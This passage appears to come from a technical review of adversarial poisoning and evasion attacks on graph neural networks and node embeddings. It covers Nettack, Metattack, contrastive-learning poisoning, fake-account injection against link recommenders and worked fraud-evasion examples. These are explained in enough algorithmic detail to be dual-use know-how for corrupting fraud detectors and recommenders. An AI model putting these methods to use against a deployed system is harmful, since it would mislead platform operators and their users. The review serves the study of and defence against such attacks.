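| Worse embeddings overall, by adding edges | PolBlogs | 6% of edges | Classification performance down by more than 23% |
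| Worse embeddings overall, by removing edges | Cora-ML | 500 edges (6.3%) | Classification F1 down 5.2% |
| Worse embeddings overall, by removing edges | Citeseer | 500 edges (13.6%) | Classification F1 down 9.7% |
| Misclassify one node | Cora-ML | The node's degree plus 3 | 78% of targets misclassified (34% with random changes) |
| Wrong scores for chosen pairs | Cora-ML | About 12.5% of edges | Link prediction performance down by almost 10% |

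The link prediction attack targets 10% of the edges and three times as many non-edges. The attacker tries to lower the scores of the edges and raise those of the non-edges without changing any target pair directly. For each possible change elsewhere in the graph, the attacker estimates the new embeddings and computes the average precision on the target pairs, then keeps the changes that lower it most. Removing edges did more damage than adding them.

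The link prediction attack needed about a thousand changes for a moderate loss of performance. The attack on single nodes looks much more efficient, but a budget of the node's degree plus three is large for one node, since it would cover deleting all its edges and adding three new ones. Low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify than well-connected ones.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also trained other models on the graphs they had altered to harm DeepWalk. Removing 500 edges from Citeseer lowered a GCN's F1 score by 8.6%. On Cora-ML, removing 250 edges lowered the GCN's score by 3.3%, but removing 500 lowered it by only 2.3%.

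### Poisoning models that compute their embeddings

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on graph contrastive learning, a newer way of learning embeddings without labels. The operator makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, for instance by dropping edges and masking features, and runs the same GCN on both. The loss is low when a node's embeddings in the two copies are similar and the embeddings of different nodes are far apart.

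The attacker trains such a model and computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix. An edge can have a large gradient just because it happens to be missing from one copy, so the attack adds up the gradients from both copies and from several random pairs of copies. It then flips the edge with the largest total gradient in the right direction and retrains the model after each flip, so a hundred changes take a hundred rounds of training.

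For link prediction, they trained on 70% of the edges and tested on 20%. On Cora, the AUC was 90.1% when the attacker could change 1% of the edges and 84.2% at 10%. On PolBlogs, it fell only from 85.8% to 85.6%. Their tables don't include results on the clean graph, so these figures show the effect of a larger budget but not the total damage. Their attack also harmed DeepWalk's link predictions more than Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did, even though the latter was designed for DeepWalk. With a 10% budget on Cora, DeepWalk's AUC was 83.9% under their attack and 88.1% under Bojchevski and Günnemann's.

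Li, Zhuang and colleagues attacked the variational graph auto-encoder. Their attacker knows the graph and roughly when the operator trains, but not the model's exact design. The attacker trains a surrogate auto-encoder, adds up its errors on the target pair of nodes over all rounds of training, and flips the edges with the largest gradients of that sum. They tested 20 false edges and 20 true ones. With a budget of 1% of Cora's edges, the attack made the retrained model predict all 20 false edges, but it suppressed only 45% of the true ones. The best competing attack reached 65% and 35%.

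The perfect score for false edges deserves some caution. One per cent of the edges is about 45 changes for a single pair, in a graph whose average node has fewer than four neighbours. The published algorithm also doesn't prevent the attacker from adding the target edge itself, which Bojchevski and Günnemann ruled out. Adding it would give the victim a positive training example for the prediction the attacker wants.

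Most of this research concerns predictions of whether an edge exists. *IGA-LWP* (2026) applies a gradient-based attack to predictions of an edge's weight, a task it describes as much less studied.

### Whether evasion is hard in this setting

Zhang, Chen and their co-authors say they study only poisoning because, for node embeddings, "evasion attack is hard to conduct due to the transductive setting", in which all nodes are present during training. They don't test this claim.

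The claim is correct for DeepWalk, whose stored vectors don't change when edges are later added or removed. But the paper's experiments attack a GCN, whose embeddings depend on the current edges even when the weights are fixed. An attacker who adds edges after training can therefore change the embeddings of nodes that were in the training graph.

The claim conflates whether a method can handle new nodes with whether its predictions respond to new edges. The methods discussed so far cover every combination of the two.

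| Method, with its learned parameters fixed | Can handle a node added after training | Predictions respond to later edge changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | no | no |
| Graph auto-encoder without features | no | yes |
| Planetoid, inductive variant | yes | no |
| Graph auto-encoder with features, GraphSAGE | yes | yes |

The auto-encoder without features has a separate row of weights for each node, so it can't handle new nodes. It still passes messages along whatever edges it receives, which leaves it open to evasion. Hamilton and colleagues note that the inductive variant of Planetoid uses edges only during training and predicts from features alone. An attacker could evade it by changing features but not edges.

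GraphSAGE shows that the limitation comes from storing vectors, not from the training objective. Its unsupervised version has much the same objective as DeepWalk. It rewards similar embeddings for nodes that occur together on random walks, but it learns functions that compute an embedding from the features of a node and its neighbours.

GraphSAGE can have the same limitation if its input features come from a transductive method. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) gives embeddings from node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk, as an example of the node attributes that GraphSAGE can use. A new node has no node2vec embedding, so a GraphSAGE model built on such attributes couldn't embed it until node2vec was retrained. An operator who computes GraphSAGE embeddings once and stores them is in a similar position to a DeepWalk user until recomputing them.

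### Evasion on graphs that change over time

*Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Li, Pang and Wang, 2024) tests evasion directly. The victim models receive ten successive snapshots of a graph and predict the edges of the eleventh. The attacker can't inspect the model, but can submit altered snapshots up to 5,000 times and see how good the predictions are. At each step, an agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses one edge to add and one to delete in all ten snapshots. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

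On Haggle, a network of contacts between 274 people, the attacker could take 751 such steps, equal to about 6% of the edges in an average snapshot. This lowered the F1 score of a model called HTGN from 0.975 to 0.742. Random changes lowered it to 0.808, so most of the damage didn't depend on choosing the edges well. On a much larger internet traffic network, 1,000 steps (0.7% of the edges) lowered HTGN's score from 0.867 to 0.765, while random changes lowered it only to 0.838. The attack had little effect on some models. On a Facebook graph, for example, it lowered the score of a dynamic GCN from 0.975 to 0.965.

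These experiments are a counterexample to the reason Zhang and colleagues give. Li, Pang and Wang kept the set of nodes fixed and trained each victim model on the same sequences they later attacked, so every node was present during training, but evasion still worked.

They are weaker evidence that a real attacker could do this. The agent learns from the F1 score, which compares the predictions with the true eleventh snapshot, and an attacker would rarely know those edges in advance. Editing all ten snapshots also means changing past records, while a spammer can usually only add new ones. Two of the three datasets change over time only because the researchers deleted edges at random from a static graph. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) avoids repeated queries by using a surrogate model to choose a small set of critical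 nodes to attack.

An attacker may not need to edit existing edges. In *LiSA*, Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025) propose injecting a group of fake accounts with no links to anyone else, designed so that the platform's link recommender suggests them to the targeted users. Users who accept the suggestions themselves create harmful edges that lower the accuracy of a node classifier on the same platform. A recommender that computes embeddings from features could suggest the fake accounts as soon as they appear, but one built on DeepWalk would first have to learn vectors for them.

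## The argument from transductive learning to poisoning

When Zügner and colleagues published their attack on graph neural networks in 2018, most research on adversarial attacks assumed a trained image classifier with fixed weights. They gave three reasons why those methods don't carry over to graphs. First, an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it in small steps. Second, nobody can check a large graph by eye, so it is hard to say when a change is too small to notice. Third, node classification is usually transductive, so the operator fits a new model to the training and test data together before predicting. They concluded that evasion attacks are "not realistic", and that an attack has to work on a model retrained on the altered graph.

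They also doubted that the usual division into poisoning and evasion suits graphs. It sorts attacks by whether they target training data or test data, but in transductive learning the test data are part of the training data. Bojchevski and Günnemann apply the same reasoning to node embeddings, where it is strongest because DeepWalk's stored vectors don't change when edges are later added or removed.

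### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The test items lie in the training graph.
2. The operator fits the model to the same graph on which it then predicts.
3. The attacker changes the graph before that fit.

If all three are true, the model that makes the predictions is trained on the altered graph. An attacker who chooses changes that cause errors in a model trained on the clean graph is therefore targeting the wrong model.

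The argument depends mainly on the requirement that training and prediction use the same graph. Test items can be in the training graph and still change before prediction. For example, an account that was present when a company trained its model in June may have different friends in July. If the two graphs are the same, any altered edge that the model uses at prediction was also there during training, so the attacker must have changed it before training.

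A benchmark such as Cora has only one graph, and the requirement holds unless a researcher deliberately breaks it. For a company, it holds only if the company refits the model before each round of predictions. We can't infer how often anyone refits a model from the fact that the test nodes are visible during training.

Other researchers agree with Zügner and colleagues that evasion is incompatible with transductive learning in the strict sense, but they give up transductive learning rather than evasion. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) starts from an evasion attacker, who by definition changes the graph after training. The training and test graphs then differ, so the paper concludes that the learning must be inductive. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, as noted earlier, take the same view. Which position is right depends on how operators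 use their models.

### The two objectives

Let G be the clean graph, G′ the altered one and Φ(G) the set of altered graphs that the budget allows. The model's predictions on G with weights θ are f_θ(G). The attacker wants a high attack loss L_atk, which measures how wrong the predictions are in the way the attacker intends, and the operator wants a low training loss L_train. In this notation, the two problems that Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, set side by side are:

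Evasion: maximise L_atk(f_θ*(G′)) over G′ in Φ(G), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G))

Poisoning: maximise L_atk(f_θ*(G′)) over G′ in Φ(G), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G′))

Here argmin_θ means the weights that minimize the training loss. The two lines differ only in the graph at the end. Sun and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore use one formula for both attacks, in which the training graph can be either clean or altered.

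For an attack on one target node v, Zügner and colleagues use the attack loss

L_atk = max over classes c ≠ c_old of (ln Z_{v,c} − ln Z_{v,c_old})

where Z holds the predicted probabilities and c_old is the target's original class. The loss is positive when some other class has a higher probability than the original one. They take poisoning as their main problem and mention evasion as a simpler variant.

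Evasion is simpler because the weights don't depend on the attacker's choice. The attacker can treat θ* as a constant and test any altered graph by running the trained model on it once. In poisoning, every candidate G′ leads to different weights, so the attacker has to solve the operator's training problem to evaluate it. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, like the attack on DeepWalk. The operator reduces the error on the labelled nodes, while the attacker tries to cause errors on test nodes and can influence the operator's solution only through the graph.

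In both cases, there are too many candidates for the attacker to try them all. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that the number grows roughly as N^(2Δ) for N nodes and Δ edge changes. Five changes to Cora-ML allow about 8 × 10³⁰ combinations. The 2018 attack takes a shortcut by choosing its changes using a simplified model with fixed weights, and retraining comes afterwards as a check.

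In the poisoning problem, the model is trained on the altered graph G′ and also makes its predictions on it. More commonly, poisoning means corrupting the training data to cause errors on clean test data, and Li, Pang and Wang define poisoning attacks on graphs this way, with a clean test graph. In the transductive setting there is no separate test graph, so an altered edge can affect the target both directly, through message passing, and indirectly, through the weights.

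### An example with three accounts

Suppose a company wants to detect fraud and knows the classes of two accounts, a (fraudulent, class 1) and b (honest, class 0). Each account has one feature, its posting rate relative to the average, which is 1 for a and −1 for b. A third account, t, is the test node. Its feature is 3, its only friend is a, and its owner is a fraudster who wants to look honest.

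The model computes h_v, the mean of the features of v and its neighbours, and predicts fraud with probability σ(w·h_v), where w is the only weight. On the clean graph,

h_a = (1 + 3)/2 = 2, h_b = −1, h_t = (3 + 1)/2 = 2

Training starts from w = 0, where every prediction is 0.5. The gradient of the loss is the sum of (prediction − label) × h over the two labelled accounts:

(0.5 − 1) × 2 + (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −1.5

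One gradient step of size 1 gives w = 1.5. The model then assigns t a fraud probability of σ(1.5 × 2) = 0.95.

Now t's owner unfriends a and befriends b. The means become

h_a = 1, h_b = (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, h_t = (3 − 1)/2 = 1

If the company keeps w = 1.5, the fraud probability for t falls only to σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the model still classifies t as a fraudster. If the company retrains the model, it trains on two accounts with the same mean and opposite labels. The gradient at w = 0 is (0.5 − 1) × 1 + (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0, so w stays at 0, which is also the best possible value. Every prediction is now 0.5, because t's owner, by moving one friendship, made the known fraudster and the known honest account indistinguishable to the model.

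Retraining doesn't always help the attacker, though. Suppose t's owner keeps the friendship with a and posts much less, which changes t's feature from 3 to −5. Then h_t = (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. With w = 1.5, the fraud probability is σ(−3) = 0.05, and the evasion attack succeeds. But a is still t's friend, so h_a also falls to −2, while h_b stays at −1. The gradient at w = 0 is now

(0.5 − 1) × (−2) + (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = 0.5

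and one step gives w = −0.5. The retrained model assigns t a fraud probability of σ(1) = 0.73. It has learned from a, whose label is fixed, that a low average posting rate indicates fraud. It also wrongly gives the honest account b a fraud probability of 0.62, but t's owner has gained nothing from that. Training until the loss stops falling gives much the same result, with w at about −0.42 and a fraud probability for t of 0.70.

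### The order of edit, fit and prediction

The same change of friends can count as evasion or poisoning, depending on when the company trains its model. Suppose the company fits its model on 1 June and again on 1 July, each time starting from w = 0, and checks all accounts on 15 June and 2 July. The table gives the fraud probability for t on each date.

| What t's owner does | Order of events up to 15 June | 15 June | 2 July |
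|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fit, predict | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moves the edge on 30 May | edit, fit, predict | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moves it on 30 May, moves it back on 5 June | edit, fit, undo, predict | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moves it on 10 June | fit, edit, predict | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Moves it on 20 June | fit, predict | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Moving an edge on 10 June is an evasion attack for the rest of the month and a poisoning attack from 1 July. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more and may not know the training dates. Moving the edge on 20 June is too late to affect the June check but still poisons the next model. If the attacker moves the edge before training and restores it afterwards, the graph looks normal on 15 June but the weights are still bad. This matches the definition Li, Pang and Wang use, because the poisoned model makes its mistake on a clean graph.

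Some cases fall between evasion and poisoning. If the company continues training from its June weights in July instead of starting again, one gradient step on the altered graph moves w from 1.5 to 0.86. This gives t a fraud probability of 0.70, compared with 0.82 under evasion and the 0.50 that the model approaches with further training.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, evaluate attacks using both orders of events. They train a model on the clean graph, pick target nodes that it classifies correctly and compute an altered graph for each target. For the evasion result, they test the original model on the altered graph. For the poisoning result, they train a new model on the altered graph and test it on the same target. In both cases, they choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate on the clean graph. An operator who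 had only seen the altered graph would have to choose those settings on it too, so their version of poisoning begins after the settings are chosen, slightly later than premise 3 might suggest.

An attacker can also alter the graph both before and after training. Erdogan and colleagues study an attacker who uses half of the budget at each stage. They consider this plausible for public graphs and for graphs collected from social media, which an attacker could alter at either stage.

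### What the attacker needs access to

An attacker can poison the training data through the company's public site, without breaking into its training system. In the three-account example, t's owner changes a friendship on the site, and the company itself copies the new edge into its training data. The attacker doesn't need to alter any labels, training code or weights.

Gosch and colleagues use separate budgets for edge and label changes in their 2026 paper on certificates, and these budgets can express this restriction. With a label budget of zero, the attacker can rewire the graph but cannot change any labels. The argument from transductive learning concerns such attackers, because a test node's presence in the training graph gives its owner some control over edges and features but none over the labels of other nodes.

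Other forms of poisoning require more from the attacker. The survey on trustworthy graph neural networks describes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker attaches a small pattern to some training nodes and changes their labels. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any node that carries the pattern. Including test nodes in training doesn't make this attack any more realistic.

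An attacker may be able to read labels without being able to change them. The attacker in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments knows the labels of the training nodes and uses them to train a surrogate model, but doesn't know the victim model's design, weights or outputs. Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack on DeepWalk doesn't need labels at all. The owner of t could need even less information, since a fraudster can guess that honest friends are better than fraudulent ones.

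### Four claims of increasing strength

Writers on this subject use transductive learning to support several claims that are worth keeping apart:

1. An attack on test nodes is also an attack on training.
2. Researchers should test attacks with retraining.
3. Poisoning is easier to carry out than evasion.
4. Poisoning does more harm than evasion.

Transductive learning supports only the first two.

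In transductive learning, an attack on test nodes is almost by definition also an attack on training, in the sense that it changes the training data. It can still leave the weights unchanged, as with the edge 5–6 on the path of six nodes. In that case, retraining from the same initial weights produces the same model as before, and evasion and poisoning give identical results.

The case for testing with retraining depends on the stricter sense of transductive learning, in which the model is fitted to the same graph it makes predictions on. The retrained model then makes the actual predictions, so a test with fixed weights can mislead. With fixed weights, posting less (0.05) looks better for t's owner than changing friends (0.82). After retraining, changing friends is the better choice (0.50 against 0.73). Zügner and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Cora-ML but reported only the results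 with retraining, because they considered poisoning harder and a better fit for the transductive setting.

Moving to the inductive setting, instead of retraining, can also make the tests more realistic. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues object to evasion tests on transductive benchmarks because a model could resist every attack by memorising the clean graph, and *EvA* (2025) repeats the objection. Both papers therefore use the inductive setting, but still study evasion.

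The claim that poisoning is easier goes beyond the original argument. The survey on trustworthy graph neural networks notes that test samples take part in training and infers that poisoning attacks are "often more practical". But Zügner and colleagues had called poisoning the more challenging attack, and Erdogan and colleagues agree. They mean it is harder to compute, because the attacker has to choose the changes before the weights exist. Carrying it out may take the same action as evasion, as it does for t's owner. Transductive learning determines which data enter training but doesn't affect how much effort it takes to change an edge.

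*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) claims the opposite, that evasion is easier. For example, it says an attacker can more easily create Facebook bots that send friend requests than gain access to Facebook's training model. This comparison assumes that poisoning requires such access. If Facebook later trained on a graph that included the bots' friendships, the same friend requests would be a poisoning attack.

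Transductive learning also does not imply that poisoning does more harm than evasion. A test node in the training graph can change the weights, but the new weights may be worse for the attacker, as they were when t's owner posted less. If posting less and changing friends were the only two edits the budget allowed, the best evasion attack would lower t's fraud probability to 0.05, while the best poisoning attack would lower it only to 0.50. If changing friends were the only edit allowed, poisoning would do more harm.

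The survey makes an even stronger claim, that an attacker can lower a model's overall performance only by poisoning, because evasion leaves the parameters unchanged. But a GCN's predictions also depend on the edges in its input graph. When Erdogan and colleagues let an evasion attacker change up to 5% of Cora's edges, the accuracy of a GCN with fixed weights fell from 78% to 41%.

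## Attacks designed to survive retraining

Two methods have shaped how researchers design poisoning attacks on graph neural networks. In Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018), the attacker chooses changes that fool a model with fixed weights and relies on them still working after retraining. In Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), the attacker calculates how each change would alter training.

### Nettack's surrogate model

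Nettack is a targeted attack, so the attacker wants one particular node misclassified. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's weights and trains a surrogate on the clean graph instead. Zügner and colleagues build this surrogate by removing the ReLU from a two-layer GCN. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix W, and the class scores for all nodes are

Â²XW

The full model would also apply softmax to these scores. That step doesn't affect the difference in log-probability between two classes, so the attacker can leave it out. For a target v with original class c_old, the attack loss given earlier becomes

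max over c ≠ c_old of ([Â²XW]_{v,c} − [Â²XW]_{v,c_old})

The surrogate makes the effect of a feature change easy to compute. Switching on feature i at node u adds [Â²]_{v,u} × (W_{i,c} − W_{i,c_old}) to the difference between node v's scores for classes c and c_old. In the earlier chain of three accounts, account c's features reached the target a with weight 1/6. If a word has a weight of 0.9 for "honest" and −0.3 for "fraudulent", adding it to account c's profile raises a's score for "honest" relative to "fraudulent" by 1.2/6 = 0.2.

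Edge changes are harder to evaluate because they alter Â², including the degree normalisation. But the attacker only needs the target's row of Â², which is zero outside the target's two-hop neighbourhood. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of this row in constant time. An attacker who edits only the target's own edges in Cora-ML has 2,809 possible edges at each step, and can compute each one's exact effect on the surrogate without retraining.

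The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and fix W.
2. List every edge and feature change that the constraints allow.
3. Compute the target's scores after each change on the list.
4. Make the change that most favours a wrong class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Train the victim model on the altered graph and check its prediction for the target.

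Retraining enters only at the last step, after the attacker has made all the choices.

Step 3 could use gradients, the usual tool for attacking image classifiers, but gradients estimate the effect of small changes, and an edge can only be added or removed whole. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients with the true change in the surrogate's loss, the two often disagreed and sometimes had opposite signs.

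### Limits on what the attacker may change

Besides setting a budget, Zügner and colleagues require the altered graph to have nearly the same degree distribution as the clean one. In many real networks, this distribution roughly follows a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. The attacker fits a separate power law to each graph's degrees, then a single one to both sets combined. If the separate curves fit noticeably better than the shared one, the attacker rejects the change.

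The threshold is so strict that the test would classify as different 95% of pairs of degree sets drawn at random from the same power law. The test checks only degrees, so a graph can pass it and still look odd in other ways.

A similar rule applies to features, which in Cora-ML are words. The attacker may add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur with words already in the paper. Without this rule, the attack inserted words such as "david" into papers on neural networks and "chemical" into papers on probabilistic models. Under both rules, Nettack still succeeded against the surrogate, typically after about three changes.

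### Nettack with fixed and retrained weights

Zügner and colleagues picked 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data, all from test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten were the nodes it classified by the widest margin, ten were those it classified by the narrowest, and twenty were chosen at random. The number of changes allowed for each target was its degree plus two.

They first compared evasion with poisoning on a GCN. In the evasion test the GCN kept its clean weights, and in the poisoning test they trained it ten times on the altered graph and averaged the results. The direct attack made the GCN misclassify almost every target in both tests. They conclude that the surrogate approximates the retrained model well enough, even though the attacker ignores retraining when choosing the changes.

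The table gives the share of Cora-ML targets that each model classified correctly after retraining. The Column Network is another message-passing model. In the random attack, the attacker connects the target to random nodes of other classes.

| Attack | GCN | Column Network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random edges at the target | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
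| Nettack, indirect | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The direct attack succeeds partly because of its large budget. At an average node in Cora-ML, the attacker can make seven or eight changes, enough to give the target more false neighbours than real ones. Nodes with more than 100 neighbours were little safer (correct classifications fell from 100% to 5%), but the attacker was also allowed more than 100 changes for each of them.

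In Nettack's indirect attack, the attacker can edit only five random neighbours of the target. On Cora-ML, its carefully chosen edges did less damage than random edges added to the target itself, so access to the target seems to matter more on that graph than skill in choosing edges. A fraudster who wants his own account cleared has that access, but someone who wants to change a stranger's classification may not.

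Indirect attacks were even weaker on PolBlogs, where the share of targets the GCN classified correctly fell only from 0.93 to 0.86. DeepWalk classified more targets correctly after the indirect attack (0.91) than before it (0.63), so changes chosen with a GCN-like surrogate can improve another model's accuracy.

Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers who see only part of the graph. They gave the attacker only the nodes closest to the target, trained the surrogate on that part, and copied the resulting changes into the full graph. The direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, though it needed more changes than with full knowledge. The indirect attack needed about 75% of the graph.

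### Differentiating through training

Metattack instead aims to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. Its effect on the weights therefore matters more, since every prediction depends on them.

Zügner and Günnemann adapt a technique for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. If the training procedure is differentiable, one can compute how a small change in a setting would affect the final loss. They treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and use this calculation to find changes to it that make the trained model worse.

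Suppose the operator trains with gradient descent for T steps, starting from random weights θ_0:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(f_{θ_t}(A))

where α is the learning rate. The graph A appears in every step, so the final weights θ_T depend on it. The gradient of the attack loss with respect to the graph, called the meta-gradient, therefore has two parts:

∇_A^meta = ∇_f L_atk · [∇_A f_{θ_T} + ∇_θ f_{θ_T} · ∇_A θ_T]

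The first part, ∇_A f, is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second part is the effect through the weights. To compute it, the attacker differentiates each training step in turn:

∇_A θ_{t+1} = ∇_A θ_t − α ∇_A ∇_θ L_train(f_{θ_t}(A))

The random starting weights don't depend on the graph, so ∇_A θ_0 is zero. Adding up the steps gives

∇_A θ_T = −α Σ ∇_A ∇_θ L_train(f_{θ_t}(A)), summed over t = 0 to T − 1

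Each term has to account for how θ_t depends on A. This is called "unrolling" the training, and the attacker must store the weights from every step to do it.

### The three accounts again

We can compute a meta-gradient by hand for the earlier example, in which the test account t is friends with the known fraudster a but not with the honest account b. One training step on the clean graph gave w = (h_a − h_b)/2 = 1.5, so t's log-odds of fraud are w·h_t = 1.5 × 2 = 3. The owner of t wants to lower this number.

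To differentiate, the attacker pretends that an edge can have any strength between 0 and 1. If t has a friendship of strength s with b, then

h_t = (4 − s)/(2 + s) and h_b = (−1 + 3s)/(1 + s)

At s = 0, the slopes are −1.5 for h_t and 4 for h_b, so the slope for w is −2. The direct part of the meta-gradient is 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, and the part through training is 2 × (−2) = −4. The same calculation for removing the friendship with a gives the second row of the table.

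| First change | Direct part | Part through training | Estimated change in log-odds | True change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Befriend b | −2.25 | −4.00 | −6.25 | −2.50 |
| Unfriend a | +0.75 | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |

The meta-gradient correctly favours befriending b, but it greatly overstates the benefit because adding a whole edge is not a small change. Most of the estimated effect comes through training. The new edge puts t's high posting rate into the average for a known honest account, so the company's model learns less from posting rates.

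After t befriends b, the attacker has to recompute everything. Unfriending a, which was useless as a first move, now lowers the log-odds from 0.5 to 0. The new meta-gradient estimate for unfriending a is −0.25, all of it from the effect on training.

### How Metattack chooses edges

Zügner and Günnemann also change one edge at a time and recompute the gradient after each change. For every pair of nodes, the attacker computes the score

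S(u, v) = ∇_{A_uv}^meta × (1 − 2A_uv)

The second factor is 1 if the nodes are unconnected and −1 if they are connected, because removing an edge lowers A_uv. The attacker then flips the highest-scoring pair that satisfies the constraints, which include Nettack's degree test and a rule against isolating any node.

The surrogate is again Â²XW, this time with softmax. For each flip, the attacker trains it from new random weights for 100 steps on the current version of the graph. The method needs far more computing resources than Nettack because it computes a gradient for every pair of nodes at every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle about 20,000 nodes.

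They also describe an approximation that needs less computation because it adds up the gradients of the loss over the course of training without differentiating through the weight updates. On Pubmed, which is close to that limit, the approximation raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4% with 5% of edges changed. A simple random method that adds edges between classes and removes edges within them reached 15.3%, but it needs the true label of every node.

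### Predicting the hidden labels

The attacker wants to cause errors on the test nodes but doesn't know their labels, and so can't compute the loss on them. One solution is to maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, in the hope that a model which fits its training data badly will also predict badly on the test nodes. But a model can also fit its training data well and still predict badly on the test nodes, so this method may miss useful attacks.

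Zügner and Günnemann propose a second solution that depends on the transductive setting. The attacker can see the test nodes' features and edges, just as the operator can. Before making any changes, the attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and predicts a class ĉ_v for each unlabelled node. The attack loss is then

L_atk = − Σ ln Z_{v,ĉ_v}, summed over unlabelled nodes v

which the attacker tries to make as large as possible after training. This resembles self-training, except that the predicted labels never enter the training of the surrogate or the victim. They serve only to estimate how much damage a change would do. If the test nodes were absent from the attacker's data, the attacker would have to fall back on the labelled nodes or find other unlabelled ones.

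In the main experiments, 10% of nodes had labels and the attacker could change 5% of the edges. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate after retraining. The "first-order" method drops the part of the meta-gradient that passes through the weights.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Random changes using all true labels | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
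| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, loss on predicted labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Metattack, loss on true test labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

The version with predicted labels generally did best among the attacks that don't need hidden labels. The exception was Cora-ML with a budget of 10%, where using the loss on labelled nodes led to a misclassification rate of 37.3%, compared with 34.5% for predicted labels. Knowing the true labels helped on PolBlogs but not on Cora-ML or Citeseer, so keeping test labels secret offers little protection if the attacker can see the rest of the graph.

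The attack does substantial damage on Cora-ML but needs many edge changes. A 5% budget allows 399 changes, and it raised the misclassification rate by 7.9 points, or about 200 of the 2,529 unlabelled nodes, which is roughly two changes per extra error. With a 1% budget, the rate rose only to 17.0%. On Citeseer, a 5% budget was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that uses only the nodes' features.

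The attack also depends more on full knowledge than Nettack does. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes in Cora-ML and had a 10% budget, the GCN's misclassification rate was 21.2%, compared with 34.5% under full knowledge. On Citeseer, the same restricted attack barely raised the rate, from 28.5% to 28.7%, although the approximation that needs less computation reached 30.9%.

Zügner and Günnemann looked for patterns in Metattack's changes and found that about 80% were new edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. The random method in the table also adds edges between classes but does much less harm. They leave open what makes Metattack's edges so damaging.

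### Exchanging weights and graphs

Another experiment separates the damage done through the weights from the damage done directly through the edges. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML (about 2,000). They trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, then tested each set on both graphs. The table gives the accuracy.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
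|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 52% |
| Poisoned | 83% | 49% |

If the operator trains on the clean graph and the attacker alters 2,000 edges afterwards, which is the evasion case, accuracy falls by only 2 points. If the operator trains on the poisoned graph and predicts on the clean one, accuracy falls by 33 points. If the operator both trains and predicts on the poisoned graph, accuracy falls by 36 points.

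Nearly all of Metattack's damage therefore comes from its effect on the learned weights. An operator who discovered the attack and removed every false edge would still have a bad model until they retrained it. This is the strongest experimental support so far that an attacker can exploit training on graphs, because tests with fixed weights would have missed almost all of the harm.

The experiment doesn't show that evasion is weak in general, because Metattack selects edges to spoil training, and an attacker who knew that the weights would stay fixed would choose different ones. The evasion attack by Erdogan and colleagues, described earlier, did far more damage to a fixed GCN on Cora with a much smaller budget. The experiment also covers only one graph, and its budget is five times that of the main Metattack experiments.

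The first-order results at the smaller budget show the same pattern. When the attacker ignored how its changes would affect the weights, it raised the misclassification rate on Cora-ML by 0.6 points instead of 7.9. This comparison doesn't isolate evasion either, because the victim was retrained and the attacker used gradients to judge whole edges.

Nettack works differently, although its targets also remain misclassified after retraining. The attacker never calculates how the false edges affect the weights, and a few of them around one unlabelled node probably change the weights very little. The target is misclassified because its new neighbours send it misleading messages, which they would also do under the old weights. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si et al., 2019) makes a similar point about earlier poisoning experiments on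 GCNs, where the changes still came from a test-time attack.

Nettack and Metattack both count as poisoning, but the difference between them matters for the argument from transductive learning. Nettack's success shows that an evasion attack can survive retraining. With Metattack, retraining can itself cause the damage, so an attacker has a reason to want the operator to retrain only when using Metattack.

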